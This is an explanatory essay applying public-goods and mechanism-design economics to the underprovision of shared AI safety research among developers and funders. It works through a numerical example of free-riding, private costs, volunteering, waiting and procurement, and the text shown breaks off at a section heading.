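# Private cost information and the underprovision of shared AI safety research

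## What shared safety research is and what it means for its cost to be private

AI safety research is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse, accidents, or behavior their makers never intended. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Other teams develop ways to monitor a model after release or to shut it down. Developers, the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") systems, do much of this work, and universities, institutes and specialist firms do the rest.

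Shared safety research means methods, tests and findings that developers can use even if they didn't produce them. A standard worry in economics is that if everyone benefits from such work no matter who pays for it, each party would rather somebody else paid. A second difficulty is that only the group doing the research knows what it costs, and that group may have good reasons to withhold or inflate the figure.

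### Which safety work is a public good

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the first condition in 1954 and Richard Musgrave the second in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. National defence is the textbook example. Scientific ideas are usually public goods too, unless a patent protects them, but the things people build from them are not, because a steam engine, for example, can pump only one mine at a time.

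Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that computing power, funding and skilled people are scarce and easy to withhold, while the knowledge from safety research often has the character of a public good. They add that intellectual property rules may delay an advance's spread, but that it tends to reach the rest of the field eventually, partly because researchers in this area often post papers and code openly.

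Published interpretability methods fit the definition well. Once a paper describes how to find the internal features a model uses, any developer with its own model can try the method without making it less useful to others. Open evaluations fit nearly as well, though a published test loses some of its value if models train on the answers. Know-how tied to one company's model fits badly. A team may spend months learning which settings of a safety filter block too much on its own system, and that knowledge could be very valuable to the team but nearly useless to anyone else, even if the company gave it away.

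A developer can also choose not to publish its research. A method kept in an internal document may be useful to many people, but only a few have access to it, which makes it what economists call a club good. So whether safety research is a public good depends partly on whether it is published. That decision comes after the work is done and will depend on who controls the result.

Findings that make systems both safer and more capable are a separate problem, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They list work that separates cleanly from capabilities, such as tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Their examples of work that does not separate cleanly include technical alignment research, reliability improvements and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily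 check). The line is blurry even in their account, where they describe interpretability as entangled with capabilities in one passage and, a little later, as work that developers can credibly separate.

Underprovision is less of a worry when a safety finding also makes models more capable, since a developer that expects a better product has its own reason to pay for the work. But the developer then has less reason to share the finding, and sharing it widely may do harm by spreading a risky capability. The theory in the following sections applies most directly to work that others can use and that does little to make models more powerful.

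### When research is worth doing, and why nobody may do it

Samuelson's condition fixes when a public good is worth producing. Because everyone uses the same unit, the benefits add up, and society should produce the good when the sum of the benefits exceeds the cost. For a good that comes in larger or smaller amounts, the same test applies to each extra unit: keep going until the combined benefit of one more unit falls to its cost. With a single all-or-nothing result, worth v₁ to the first party, v₂ to the second and so on, the condition is

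v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c

where c is the cost of the cheapest provider. No single v has to exceed c, and that gap is where the trouble starts.

Free-riding can occur even when everyone knows the cost, as in a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. The total benefit is 200, so they ought to build it, and if they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only Bob pays, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whether Sally pays (100 beats 25) or doesn't (0 beats −50), and the same holds for Sally. As a result, neither pays and the station isn't built.

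The result does depend on the rules. Suppose Bob and Sally each pledge 75 on the condition that the project is cancelled if the pledges fall short. Neither can then gain by pledging less, because that would cancel the project. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* starts from the known result that contributors can provide an all-or-nothing good efficiently in this way when they know its cost. It finds that when the cost is uncertain at the time of pledging, the good is often underprovided in every equilibrium, that is, in every outcome where no party gains by changing its own choice alone. For some probability distributions, an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty is enough to cause this. The model covers uncertainty shared by all contributors rather than a cost known to only one of them, but its result is a first sign that information about costs matters as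 much as the temptation to free-ride.

Several authors apply the free-riding argument directly to AI. Blomquist and colleagues write that markets may provide too little safety because a company bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding on others' safety investments among the barriers to cooperation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) infers that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied, because research in general has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the research needed for safety will be exploratory rather than incremental. These are inferences from economic theory, not measurements of the shortfall.

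Theory also gives mixed predictions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The upstream provider may invest too little in safety because the other firms do not fully compensate it for the surplus it creates, whereas competition generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), produced by a conference of AI scientists from several regions, includes examples of research that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest, though a developer willing to share a result would not necessarily pay to produce it.

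A second market failure is often discussed alongside free-riding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that many harms from AI fall on outsiders, so companies have too little reason to fund research that would reduce them. That would be true even if there were only one developer, with nobody to free-ride on. The two failures add up because a result may both help other developers and protect the public, and the company that pays for it may capture neither gain.

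### Why the provider knows the cost and others do not

A safety project at a developer uses computing power, staff time and often access to an unreleased model. An outsider can look up what chips rent for and make a fair guess at salaries, but cannot look up what the developer gives up by using them for safety work. The same chips could train or run a product, and the same engineers could improve one. If the safety work delays a release, the cost of the delay depends on sales forecasts that no company shares with its competitors.

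A team's cost also depends on how likely it is to fail. Suppose each attempt at some result costs 20. A team that succeeds half the time will spend 40 on average to get the result, while a team that succeeds one time in four will spend 80. An auditor who inspects the invoices for a single attempt sees 20 in both cases. The odds of success depend on what the team has tried before, how good its people are, and whether its model suits the method, and the team can judge these better than anyone outside it. Research teams often misjudge their own odds too, so a "private cost" is strictly the provider's own best estimate, which is better than the range of possibilities that everyone else has to work with.

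Private cost information does damage mainly because providers have reason to misstate it. The Nobel Prize organisation gives the example of pollution in *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*. Companies know their own costs of cutting emissions, and every company will claim high costs unless doing so also obliges it to keep its activity low. Similarly, a research provider that expects to be reimbursed has reason to overstate its costs, as does a developer that hopes a competitor will do the work instead.

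### Private costs and private valuations

Much of the classic theory of public goods assumes that everyone knows what a good such as a bridge costs, but that how much each person values it is private information. Clarke (1971) starts from a government that lacks information about individual preferences, and Ledyard and Groves (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, allow consumers to understate their preferences and free-ride. Recent work often keeps this set-up. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) and *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) both treat public goods with private values and a known cost.

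The best-known remedy is the Groves–Clarke mechanism. Each person reports what the good is worth to them after paying their share of the cost, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to at least zero. Each person then receives a side payment equal to the sum of everyone else's reports, or pays that amount if the sum is negative. This makes each person's gain equal to the whole group's gain, so nobody benefits from lying. In the radio example, Bob and Sally each report 25 and each receive 25, so outsiders must provide 50 for a project whose entire surplus is 50. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* gives the general formula, in which the payments to n users leave a deficit of n − 1 times the surplus, before any charge for taking part.

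Private costs resemble private valuations in that one party knows a number that others need and has a reason to misstate it. But people understate how much they value a good to pay less, whereas providers overstate its cost to receive more or to pass the job on. Unknown valuations make it unclear whether the good is worth producing. Unknown costs also make it unclear who should produce it, a question that hardly arises for a bridge with a published price. Results from the valuation literature should therefore be applied to safety research with some care. In practice, developers probably keep both their costs and their valuations private, since a company may not say how much a safety result would help it. The example below assumes that benefits are public to isolate the effect of private costs.

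### A running example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, could each carry out the same piece of safety research. Each gains 60 from the result, whoever produces it. Each developer's cost is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100, independent of the other's. Each developer knows its own cost but only the range of the other's.

AI Impacts (2016), using the political economist Scott Barrett's classification, puts the technical problem of AI safety, taken by itself, among the "single best effort" goods, along with asteroid defence. For such goods, one result is enough and a second copy adds nothing. This does not apply to all safety work; monitoring, for instance, may be only as effective as the least careful developer makes it.

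The total benefit is 120 and no cost exceeds 100, so Samuelson's condition always holds, and the developer with the lower cost should always do the research. The lower of the two costs averages 33.3, which leaves an average surplus of 86.7. This is the first best, the best outcome attainable if everyone knew all the costs.

Free-riding alone reduces the amount of shared research, even when both developers' costs are public. If no money changes hands and each developer acts in its own interest, a developer would rather do the work than go without the result only if its cost is below 60, so one with a higher cost will never do it alone.

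| Costs | How often | What happens | Average loss against the first best in such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One below 60, one above | 48% | The cheaper developer produces | 0 |
| Both below 60 | 36% | One produces, perhaps the dearer one | 0 to 20 |
| Both above 60 | 16% | Nobody produces | 46.7 |

The average surplus falls from 86.7 to 79.2 if the lower-cost developer always does the research in the middle row, and to 72 if the higher-cost one always does. The outcome can be even worse. With costs of 40 and 50, each developer would do the research if it had to, but would much rather the other did. If each takes a chance on the other doing it, there is an equilibrium in which the research goes undone five times in nine.

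The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats a standoff of this sort, known as a game of chicken, as a different problem from free-riding. It also separates cases where some people ride on the efforts of others from cases where nobody produces anything to ride on. The table includes both. Money is most needed in the bottom row, where the costs are 70 and 90. A payment of 20 from B to A would leave A ahead by 10 and B by 40, but A will not start without a payment.

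### Rules for producing and paying

Such a payment is easy to set when both sides know that A's cost is 70. Otherwise, they need a rule for setting it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such rules. A mechanism determines who produces the research and who pays what, based on what the parties report. The part that determines the payments is called the payment rule.

Under one seemingly fair rule, both developers report their costs, the one with the lower report does the research, and the other pays it half that reported cost. This rule has budget balance, which means that the payments among the parties require no outside money. But it lacks incentive compatibility, which means that reporting one's true cost is in one's own interest. Suppose A's cost is 40 and A expects B to report honestly. A's average gain is 44 if it tells the truth and 47 if it claims 60, which is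 its best possible report. When A claims 60, B does the research whenever B's cost is between 40 and 60, even though A could have done it for less.

The rule may also violate the participation constraint, which requires that each party do at least as well by joining as by refusing. If both parties report honestly and A's cost is 40, B pays 20 and keeps 40 of its 60. If B refused and A went ahead alone, as a developer with a cost of 40 might, B would keep all 60. Whether B joins therefore depends on the default outcome, meaning what each party gets if it refuses or the talks fail. If B thought its refusal would end the project, it would willingly pay the 20.

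Each of these conditions is easy to satisfy alone. The Groves–Clarke payments secure honesty but create a large deficit, while the half-the-cost rule avoids a deficit but does not secure honesty. The second best is the best outcome that any mechanism can reach while costs stay private, subject to whichever conditions it has to meet. In some settings it equals the first best, and in others it falls well short.

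The two developers face three questions. The first is who does the research. It ought to be the developer with the lower cost, but somebody has to find out which one that is. The second is who pays: the developer that does the work, the one that benefits from it, or an outside funder such as a government or a foundation. The third is who owns the result, and the models and computing power behind it. Ownership here means the right to decide how to use an asset or result in situations that no agreement covers, and some will always arise because no agreement covers everything. For example, A and B may agree on who writes a test and who pays for it, then find two years later that B wants to adapt the test to a kind of model that neither foresaw. If A owns the test, it can refuse or name a price, and if B expects this, it will want to pay less at the outset. This analysis assumes that the developers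 do not mind each other's success, but real developers have, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) puts it, "an incentive to beat out competitors".

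## Voluntary provision when no one is paid

In the simplest case, each developer decides alone whether to do the research, and no money changes hands. If costs are public and the developer with the lower cost does the research whenever it would gain from doing so, the research goes undone only 16% of the time. If costs are private, neither developer knows whether its cost is the lower one.

### One decision each

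Suppose A and B decide at the same moment. If A does the research, it gets 60 minus its cost for certain. If A holds back, it gets 60 when B does the work and nothing when B doesn't. Producing therefore pays for A only if its cost is less than 60 times the chance that B does nothing. That makes A's best plan a cut-off: produce if the cost is below some number t, and otherwise hold back. B reasons the same way. If B's cut-off is t, B does nothing with probability 1 − t/100, and a developer whose cost is exactly t must be indifferent between the two choices:

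t = 60(1 − t/100)

The solution is t = 37.5. There is no other equilibrium with these numbers, even if A and B may use different cut-offs.

A developer with a cost of 50 would do the research if it were the only one that could, for a net gain of 10. With a second developer who might do it, the first holds back, because a 37.5% chance of getting the benefit of 60 at no cost is worth 22.5. Each developer holds back with probability 62.5%, so nobody does the research 39% of the time. Exactly one developer does it 47% of the time, and it is always the one with the lower cost. Both do it 14% of the time, and the second copy is wasted.

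The political economists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal developed much of the theory of such games from 1984 onwards. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) gives the general condition for a group in which a minimum number of members must act. The cut-off equals a member's benefit times the chance that the member's action is decisive. When one volunteer is enough, a member is decisive only if everyone else holds back, which gives the equation above.

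### How much of the loss comes from private costs

The average surplus in this equilibrium is 59.1, against a first best of 86.7. It was 79.2 when costs were public and the cheaper developer did the research. On this comparison, free-riding reduces surplus by 7.5 and private information reduces it by another 20.1. About 16.6 of that 20.1 is lost when nobody does the research even though one developer's cost is below 60. The other 3.5 is lost to duplicated work.

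The comparison slightly favors public costs because it assumes that A and B settle on the developer with the lower cost. If each instead randomized between doing the research and leaving it to the other whenever both costs were below 60, the research would go undone 25% of the time even with public costs, and the surplus would be 64.8. Private information would then account for only 5.7 of the loss. So its main harm in this example is that it hides which developer should act. Public costs reveal this, but they don't force that developer to act.

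Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that a party may become more likely to volunteer as uncertainty about costs grows. The running example shows the same effect when compared with a case in which both developers have a publicly known cost of exactly 50. Neither is then the natural candidate, and in the equilibrium where they behave alike, each produces only one time in six, compared with 37.5% of the time when costs are private and range from 0 to 100. The improvement comes from the range, which gives some developers low costs, and not from keeping the costs secret.

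### Adding developers

If there is a third developer, C, with the same benefit and the same range of costs, a developer's work is needed only if neither of the others does the research. The condition becomes t = 60(1 − t/100)², and the cut-off falls to 29.7. Nobody does the research 35% of the time, compared with 6% when costs are public, which is the chance that all three costs are above 60.

| | Two developers | Three developers |
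|---|---|---|
| Public costs, cheapest developer acts | 16% undone | 6% undone |
| Private costs, one decision each | 39% undone | 35% undone |

Adding a third developer makes it more likely that at least one has a low cost, whether costs are public or private. With public costs, nothing offsets this benefit, because the developer with the lowest cost knows it can't rely on the others to do the research. With private costs, each developer relies a little more on the others, which lowers the cut-off. If the cut-off had stayed at 37.5, the failure rate would have dropped from 39% to 24%, but the lower cut-off cancels about two thirds of that improvement. Even with ten developers, the research goes undone 21% of the time, compared with about 0.01% if costs were public.

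Battaglini and Palfrey show that when one volunteer is enough and costs can be arbitrarily close to zero, the probability of failure approaches zero as the group grows, because someone will almost certainly have a very low cost. The assumption about costs matters a lot, and it may not hold for frontier safety research, which needs skilled staff and scarce computing power whoever does it.

The table gives the share of cases in which nobody does the research when costs are instead spread evenly between some floor and 100.

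| Lowest possible cost | Two, public | Two, private | Three, public | Three, private | Very many, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 39% | 6% | 35% | near 0% |
| 20 | 25% | 51% | 13% | 49% | 33% |
| 50 | 64% | 83% | 51% | 83% | 83% |

Raising the minimum cost also raises the average cost, so the public-cost columns get worse too. The last column has a different explanation. Even a developer with the lowest cost, 20, will act only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance (20 divided by 60) that nobody else will. If that chance were lower, every developer would leave the work to the others, so the failure rate can't settle below a third, however many developers there are.

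With a floor of 50, adding a third developer slightly raises the chance of failure, from 82.6% to 83.0%. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) similarly proves that if costs are identical and publicly known, the best chance of success when all members behave alike falls as the group grows. Weesie found that provision may rise with group size if uncertainty is high enough. The two results are consistent because a narrow range of costs is close to a single known cost.

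The relevant cost is net of anything the developer enjoys about doing the work. *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988), by Palfrey and Rosenthal, analyses people whose altruism others cannot observe precisely. A developer that wants to be the one doing safety research has a net cost lower than its spending, and its rivals can only guess how much lower. One very committed developer could therefore bring the lowest net cost close to zero.

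### If the developers can wait

In the game so far, each developer gets a single chance to act. If developers can wait instead, one with a cost of 45 may well change its mind after a month passes and nobody has done the research. Some research that would never have been done in the single-chance game is then done late.

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, studied how parties who are identical except for their private costs wait for one another to supply a public good. Economists call this a war of attrition. In shared safety research, each developer can do the work now or wait in the hope that another will. Waiting saves a developer the whole cost if another acts in the meantime, and otherwise delays its net gain. A low-cost developer saves less by waiting and has a larger net gain to delay, so the developer with the lowest cost acts first. As time passes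 and no one acts, each developer becomes surer that the others' costs are high.

If future gains lose value at a rate r per year, a developer with cost c is indifferent when the chance per year that the other gives in has fallen to r(60 − c)/c. In the running example, this leads a developer with cost c to wait

(1/r) × [2.5 ln(1 − c/100) − 1.5 ln(1 − c/60)]

years. At 10% a year, that is about six months for a cost of 20, nearly four years for a cost of 40 and more than nine years for a cost of 50. A developer with a cost above 60 never gives in.

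The research now goes permanently undone only 16% of the time, the same as with public costs. When it is done, the developer with the lower cost does it and nobody repeats it, but delay reduces the average surplus from 79.2 to 66.7. A higher discount rate r doesn't change this figure, because if r doubled, the developers would wait half as long and lose the same share of the value.

Delay, too, results largely from private information. If benefits shrink over time and everyone knows who has the lowest cost, there is only one equilibrium in which threats to hold out are credible, and in it the lowest-cost party volunteers immediately. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020), a cryptocurrency security paper that uses this result, credits the proof to Weesie (1993). The result is also a good reason to assume, as the benchmark for public costs, that the lower-cost developer acts.

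Li (2026), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, restates Bliss and Nalebuff's result that, as the group grows, the share of the good's value lost to delay approaches the lowest possible cost divided by the benefit. If costs can be zero, the loss disappears. If no cost can be below 20 and the benefit is 60, a third of the value is lost however many developers there are. With a discount rate of 10%, the average wait in a very large group would be five years. The last column of the table above has the same fraction, but there it is the chance of getting no result at all.

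### When the parties differ

Real developers differ in size, skill and how much they care about safety, and they know something about each other's differences. Li's model allows for this. It makes costs public and values private, the reverse of the running example, but a party's timing depends only on the ratio of the two. At most one party has any chance of acting at the very start. At least two are in the contest from the beginning, and others may stay out until the active ones have slowed down enough to make joining worthwhile. Li notes that Shinsuke Kambe found a similar pattern in 2019 with public values and private costs.

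Other things equal, a party with a lower cost or less patience acts sooner. A party also acts sooner if others believe it is more likely to value the good highly, even when its actual value is no higher than theirs. The others wait longer because they expect it to act soon, so it has less to gain from waiting. Li doesn't study AI, but the model suggests that a developer with a public reputation for caring about safety would do more of the shared work, because competitors could leave more of it to that developer.

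Li illustrates the model with the patrolling of the Mekong River. After an attack on two Chinese cargo ships in 2011, China took the lead in regional security that Thailand, Laos and Myanmar had long neglected. The attack had visibly raised how much China could value that security. The case fits the model, but a single case chosen to illustrate a theory is weak evidence for it.

### What talk can add without money

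Developers could also talk before deciding. Battaglini and Palfrey ask how much this helps when the organisation bringing the developers together can only collect messages and recommend who should act, without paying or compelling anyone. Developers must have reason to answer honestly and to follow the recommendation. Battaglini and Palfrey call the second requirement obedience.

Obedience rules out some otherwise attractive schemes. A and B could toss a coin to decide who does the research. Even a developer with a cost of 100 would agree to this beforehand if the alternative were no research, since its benefit would be 60 and its expected cost 50. If the result were binding, the research would always happen and the average surplus would be 70. But a developer that lost the toss with a cost of 80 would not do the work. The coin toss works without compulsion only if the benefit to each developer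 is at least as large as the highest possible cost. In that case the developers only have to agree on who does the research.

In Battaglini and Palfrey's alternative, the organisation asks each member whether it will volunteer to act. If enough members volunteer, the organisation picks as many as it needs at random, and otherwise nobody acts. Volunteering is less risky than acting alone, because a volunteer may not have to do the work. In the running example, the cut-off rises from 37.5 to 43.4, failure falls from 39% to 32%, and duplication disappears. The surplus rises from 59.1 to 66.8, which closes a little more than a quarter of the gap to the first best.

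The call for volunteers is provably close to the best possible scheme for large groups, but not for groups of two. In this two-party example, an agreed order does slightly better. If A decides first and publicly, A acts when its cost is below 24, and if A does not act, B acts when its own cost is below 60. The probability of failure is then 30% and the surplus is 67.0. The scheme works only if A cannot act later, because B would otherwise wait for A to do so.

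Talk helps far more when the research needs both developers, such as a comparison of their unreleased models. Suppose each gains 60 only if both take part, and each one's cost is drawn from the usual range. Without talk, no developer with a cost above 60 takes part. Each therefore has at most a 60% chance of being joined by the other, so taking part is worthwhile only at a cost below 36 (60% of 60). That lowers the limit to 21.6, and so on down to zero, so neither developer takes part even when its cost is low. With a call for volunteers, each has to do its part only if the other volunteers too. Each then volunteers whenever its cost is below 60, and the joint work happens 36% of the time. Two self-interested developers could do no better with public costs and no payments.

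Battaglini and Palfrey's results are less encouraging for large groups. If the number of people who must act grows faster than the two-thirds power of the group's size, the chance of success eventually falls to zero whether or not the group is organised, though it falls much more slowly in organised groups. In one of their examples, unorganised groups of 200 or more never succeed, while organised groups of over 10,000 still succeed more than 20% of the time. There are few frontier developers, so the small-group results probably matter more for them.

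### Which version fits safety research

| Private costs, no payments | Research never done | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One decision each | 39% | 59.1 |
| Call for volunteers | 32% | 66.8 |
| Waiting | 16% | 66.7 |
| Binding coin toss | 0% | 70.0 |

The waiting game seems to fit research on methods that will stay useful for years, because a developer that skips an interpretability problem this year can take it up next year. But the model assumes that everyone sees immediately when somebody acts. Research takes months and companies can keep internal projects quiet, so B may start work that A has half finished, which would bring back some of the duplication from the one-decision game.

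The chance to wait may not help developers when research has to be ready by a fixed date. For example, a test for a dangerous capability is most useful before a model with that capability goes on sale. If delay does no harm until the deadline and the result is useless afterwards, each developer can hold out until the last moment when starting is still useful. They then face the one-decision game again, with the same 39% failure rate.

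Many results probably lie in between, losing value steadily as the systems they apply to go out of date. The waiting game above understates the loss for these results because it discounts costs along with benefits. If the benefit of 60 shrank by 10% a year and the cost did not, a developer with a cost of 50 that had not acted within two years never would. Some delays would again become permanent failures. The size of the loss depends heavily on how quickly safety results lose value, which is an empirical question that these models don't address.

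A call for volunteers looks most useful for work with a deadline, where waiting cannot settle which developer does it, and for joint work, which may not happen without a call. But neither waiting nor a call for volunteers helps when both developers' costs are above 60, because neither developer will then do the research unless somebody pays or compels them to.

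## Buying research from a provider who knows its own cost

The simplest way to pay for research that no developer would do unaided is for a government or foundation to buy the result. Suppose for now that the provider is a university group or specialist firm with no AI system of its own, so it gains only the payment. The funder values the result at 120, the combined benefit to A and B, and the provider's cost is again equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100. Buying is always worthwhile and would create an average surplus of 70, but a funder that cares only about the result and its own spending will buy just 60% of the time.

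### Why a funder refuses purchases worth making

Suppose the funder names a price and pays it on delivery. The provider accepts if its cost is below the price. A higher price makes acceptance more likely, but the funder also pays it when a lower price would have been enough.

| Price | Result bought | Funder's average gain | Provider's average rent | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 32 | 8 | 40 |
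| 60 | 60% | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 80 | 80% | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 100 | 100% | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The funder does best at 60. The fourth column shows the information rent, which is the payment above cost that a low-cost provider keeps because it could have claimed a higher cost.

A single price is crude, and the funder might hope to do better by asking the provider for its cost and paying accordingly. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) solved a problem of this kind for a government that sets a monopoly's prices and subsidies according to the cost the firm reports. The same reasoning works for research.

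Let q(c) be the chance that the funder buys when the provider reports a cost of c, and t(c) the average payment. An honest provider gains

U(c) = t(c) − c × q(c)

A provider with cost c could instead claim a slightly higher cost, c + d. It would then collect the same payment as a provider whose cost really was c + d, while doing the work for d less. To keep it honest, the funder must let it gain at least as much by telling the truth. So each time the cost falls by one unit, the rent has to rise by q, the chance of a purchase. The provider with the highest cost needs no rent, only enough to cover its cost, which is the participation constraint. Adding up from there gives

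U(c) = the sum of q(x) over all costs x between c and 100

Buying from a provider with cost x therefore raises the rent of every provider with a cost below x. If F(x) is the probability that the cost is below x, and f(x) is the probability density at x, the extra rent for each purchase from that cost type is F(x)/f(x). The funder's average gain is then the average of

q(c) × [v − c − F(c)/f(c)]

where v is the value of the result. The funder should buy whenever the bracket is positive, that is, when

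c + F(c)/f(c) < v

The left-hand side is the virtual cost. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, F(c)/f(c) equals c, so the virtual cost is 2c and the funder buys only if c is below 60. Every provider that sells then receives 60, as under the fixed price. No scheme of reports and payments gives this funder more than 36.

Buying from a provider with a cost of 70 would create a surplus of 50, but the funder would have to raise its price to 70 for everyone, including the providers that would have accepted 60.

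The same rule applies to research that comes in larger or smaller amounts. Suppose the benefit per unit of extra work starts at 120 and falls steadily to zero when the program is complete, while the cost per unit is constant. The efficient amount for a provider with a cost of 30 is three quarters of the program, but under the optimal rule it does half. Only a provider with a cost of zero does the efficient amount, because there is no lower-cost provider who could pretend to have that cost.

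The funder loses less when it knows more about the provider's cost. If it could establish that the cost was at least 50, the virtual cost would be 2c − 50 and it would buy whenever the cost was at most 85, which happens 70% of the time. Raising the lowest possible cost to 50 makes failure less common for a funder with a single provider, because the narrower range leaves less room for exaggeration, whereas it made failure much more common when developers acted voluntarily.

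The rule also requires the funder not to raise its offer after a provider rejects it. If a provider turns down 60, the funder learns that the cost is between 60 and 100, and its best second offer would be 90. A provider with a cost of 50 that expects this second offer will refuse 60 and wait for 90, since waiting raises its gain from 10 to 40. A funder that runs a new round every year may find it hard to convince applicants that no better offer will follow.

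All of this assumes that the funder can put probabilities on the provider's cost. Guo and Shmaya (2025) revisit Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator that has no probabilities and wants a policy that does fairly well whatever the truth is. Such a policy can be judged by its largest possible regret, where regret is how much less the regulator gains than it would have if it had known the cost. By this measure, a funder that must name one price and knows only that the cost lies between 0 and 100 should again choose 60. At that price it may overpay by up to 60 or miss a gain of up to 60, and any other price makes one of these amounts larger. So the answer of 60 doesn't depend entirely on assuming that all costs are equally likely.

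### Two providers and a reserve price

A second provider helps the funder because it raises the chance that at least one provider has a low cost, and because each provider has to worry about losing the work to the other.

Suppose each provider reports its cost, and the provider with the lower report wins if that report is below 60. The funder pays the winner the other provider's reported cost, up to a maximum of 60, called the reserve price. Each provider does best by reporting its true cost, because its report affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. Both costs are above 60 in 16% of cases, so the funder buys in the other 84%.

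| | Result bought | Funder's average gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, price of 60 | 60% | 36.0 | 54.0 |
| Two providers, no reserve price | 100% | 53.3 | 86.7 |
| Two providers, reserve price of 60 | 84% | 57.6 | 79.2 |

Finding a second provider is worth more to the funder than setting the best price for one. With two providers, the reserve price adds only 4.3 to the funder's gain and reduces total surplus by 7.5. The total surplus of 79.2 in the last row is the same as two developers achieved without payments when their costs were public, because in both cases the cheaper provider does the work if its cost is below 60. The developers stopped at 60 because that was their own benefit, whereas the funder stops there to avoid paying rent.

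The reserve price stays at 60 however many providers compete. With three, the funder fails to buy 6% of the time. The calculation assumes that the providers' costs are independent. If they lease the same chips and hire from the same small pool of researchers, their costs will tend to move together, which helps the funder. If their costs are always identical, competition drives the price down to cost, providers earn no rent, and the funder has no reason to set a reserve price below 100. But providers that know each other well may also agree not to compete, which would leave the funder in the same position as with a single provider.

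An auction also gives the funder cost figures, whereas a fixed price shows only whether the cost was above or below 60. Xu, Zhou and Zhu, in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Government Funding Allocation in Pharmaceutical R&D*, point out that public funders want accurate cost information from firms because it helps them design subsidies. But firms may misreport their costs. A provider that expects a low bid today to lead to a low price next year has a new reason to bid high.

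### What public money costs

So far the funder has treated the provider's rent as a pure loss, but a government might not. If it cares about everyone in the economy, a payment to a university group is only a transfer. The payment is still costly because it is funded by taxes, which discourage some of the activity they fall on. Economists express this as a cost of public funds of 1 + λ, where λ is the loss for each unit raised. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, estimated λ from data on French urban transport.

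A government that counts the provider's gain but loses λ on each unit it pays should buy when

(1 + λ)c + λF(c)/f(c) < v

The rent now has a weight of only λ. If λ is 0.3, the left-hand side is 1.6c and the government buys up to a cost of 75. If it knew the cost, it would pay exactly that and buy up to 92.3. Part of the shortfall from 100 would therefore remain even without private information, because some results are not worth buying when government money is this expensive.

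| Loss per unit of money raised | Buys up to, cost known | Buys up to, cost private |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 85.7 |
| 0.3 | 92.3 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |

When λ is zero, the distortion disappears. The government offers 100, always gets the result, and doesn't mind that half the payment is rent on average. Baron and Myerson describe an extreme version of this policy, in which the regulator gives the firm the entire social surplus and lets it decide, so the firm makes the efficient choice out of self-interest. For research, this means paying the provider 120, the full value of the result. The public then keeps nothing, so a regulator that cares more about consumers than about the firm's profit would not adopt this policy.

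In this example, the distortion is already gone when λ is 0.1, because even the most expensive provider costs well under 120. With a λ of 0.3 and two competing providers, the government would set its reserve price at 75 and buy 94% of the time. Underprovision is modest in that case, and it depends as much on how many teams can do the work as on the cost of raising tax money.

A foundation doesn't raise taxes, but its budget is limited, so it can't spend what it pays in rent on another project. That puts it closer to the funder that buys 60% of the time. The one exception is when the provider is a nonprofit that would spend its rent on further safety research, because the foundation then loses much less by overpaying.

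Some authorities can set rules but not make payments. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) solves Baron and Myerson's problem for such a regulator. The best policy is often a simple cap on the firm's price, and the best cap can still be so low that high-cost firms drop out.

### When the funder can check the bill

Many research funders see invoices, which Baron and Myerson's regulator does not. If the provider could do nothing to change its cost, the funder could reimburse the bill and pay no rent. But a provider with guaranteed reimbursement has no reason to economize. Suppose the provider could cut the bill by 20 through effort that costs it the equivalent of 10. It would make the effort under a fixed price, because it would keep the saving, but not under full reimbursement, so a net gain of 10 would be lost.

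Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied a buyer that sees a firm's final cost but not how efficient the firm was to begin with or how hard it worked. The buyer's best policy is to offer a menu of contracts, each with a fixed fee and a rule for sharing any overrun. A provider that expects low costs picks a contract close to a fixed price, because it will keep what it saves. One that expects high costs picks a contract that reimburses more, and then works less hard than it should. The funder tolerates this because generous reimbursement makes the high-cost contract less attractive to a low-cost provider. Private cost information therefore leads to too little effort as well as refused purchases.

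This approach probably suits a university group or a testing firm better than an AI developer, because a developer's costs may include product delays, which don't appear on invoices.

### When the research may fail

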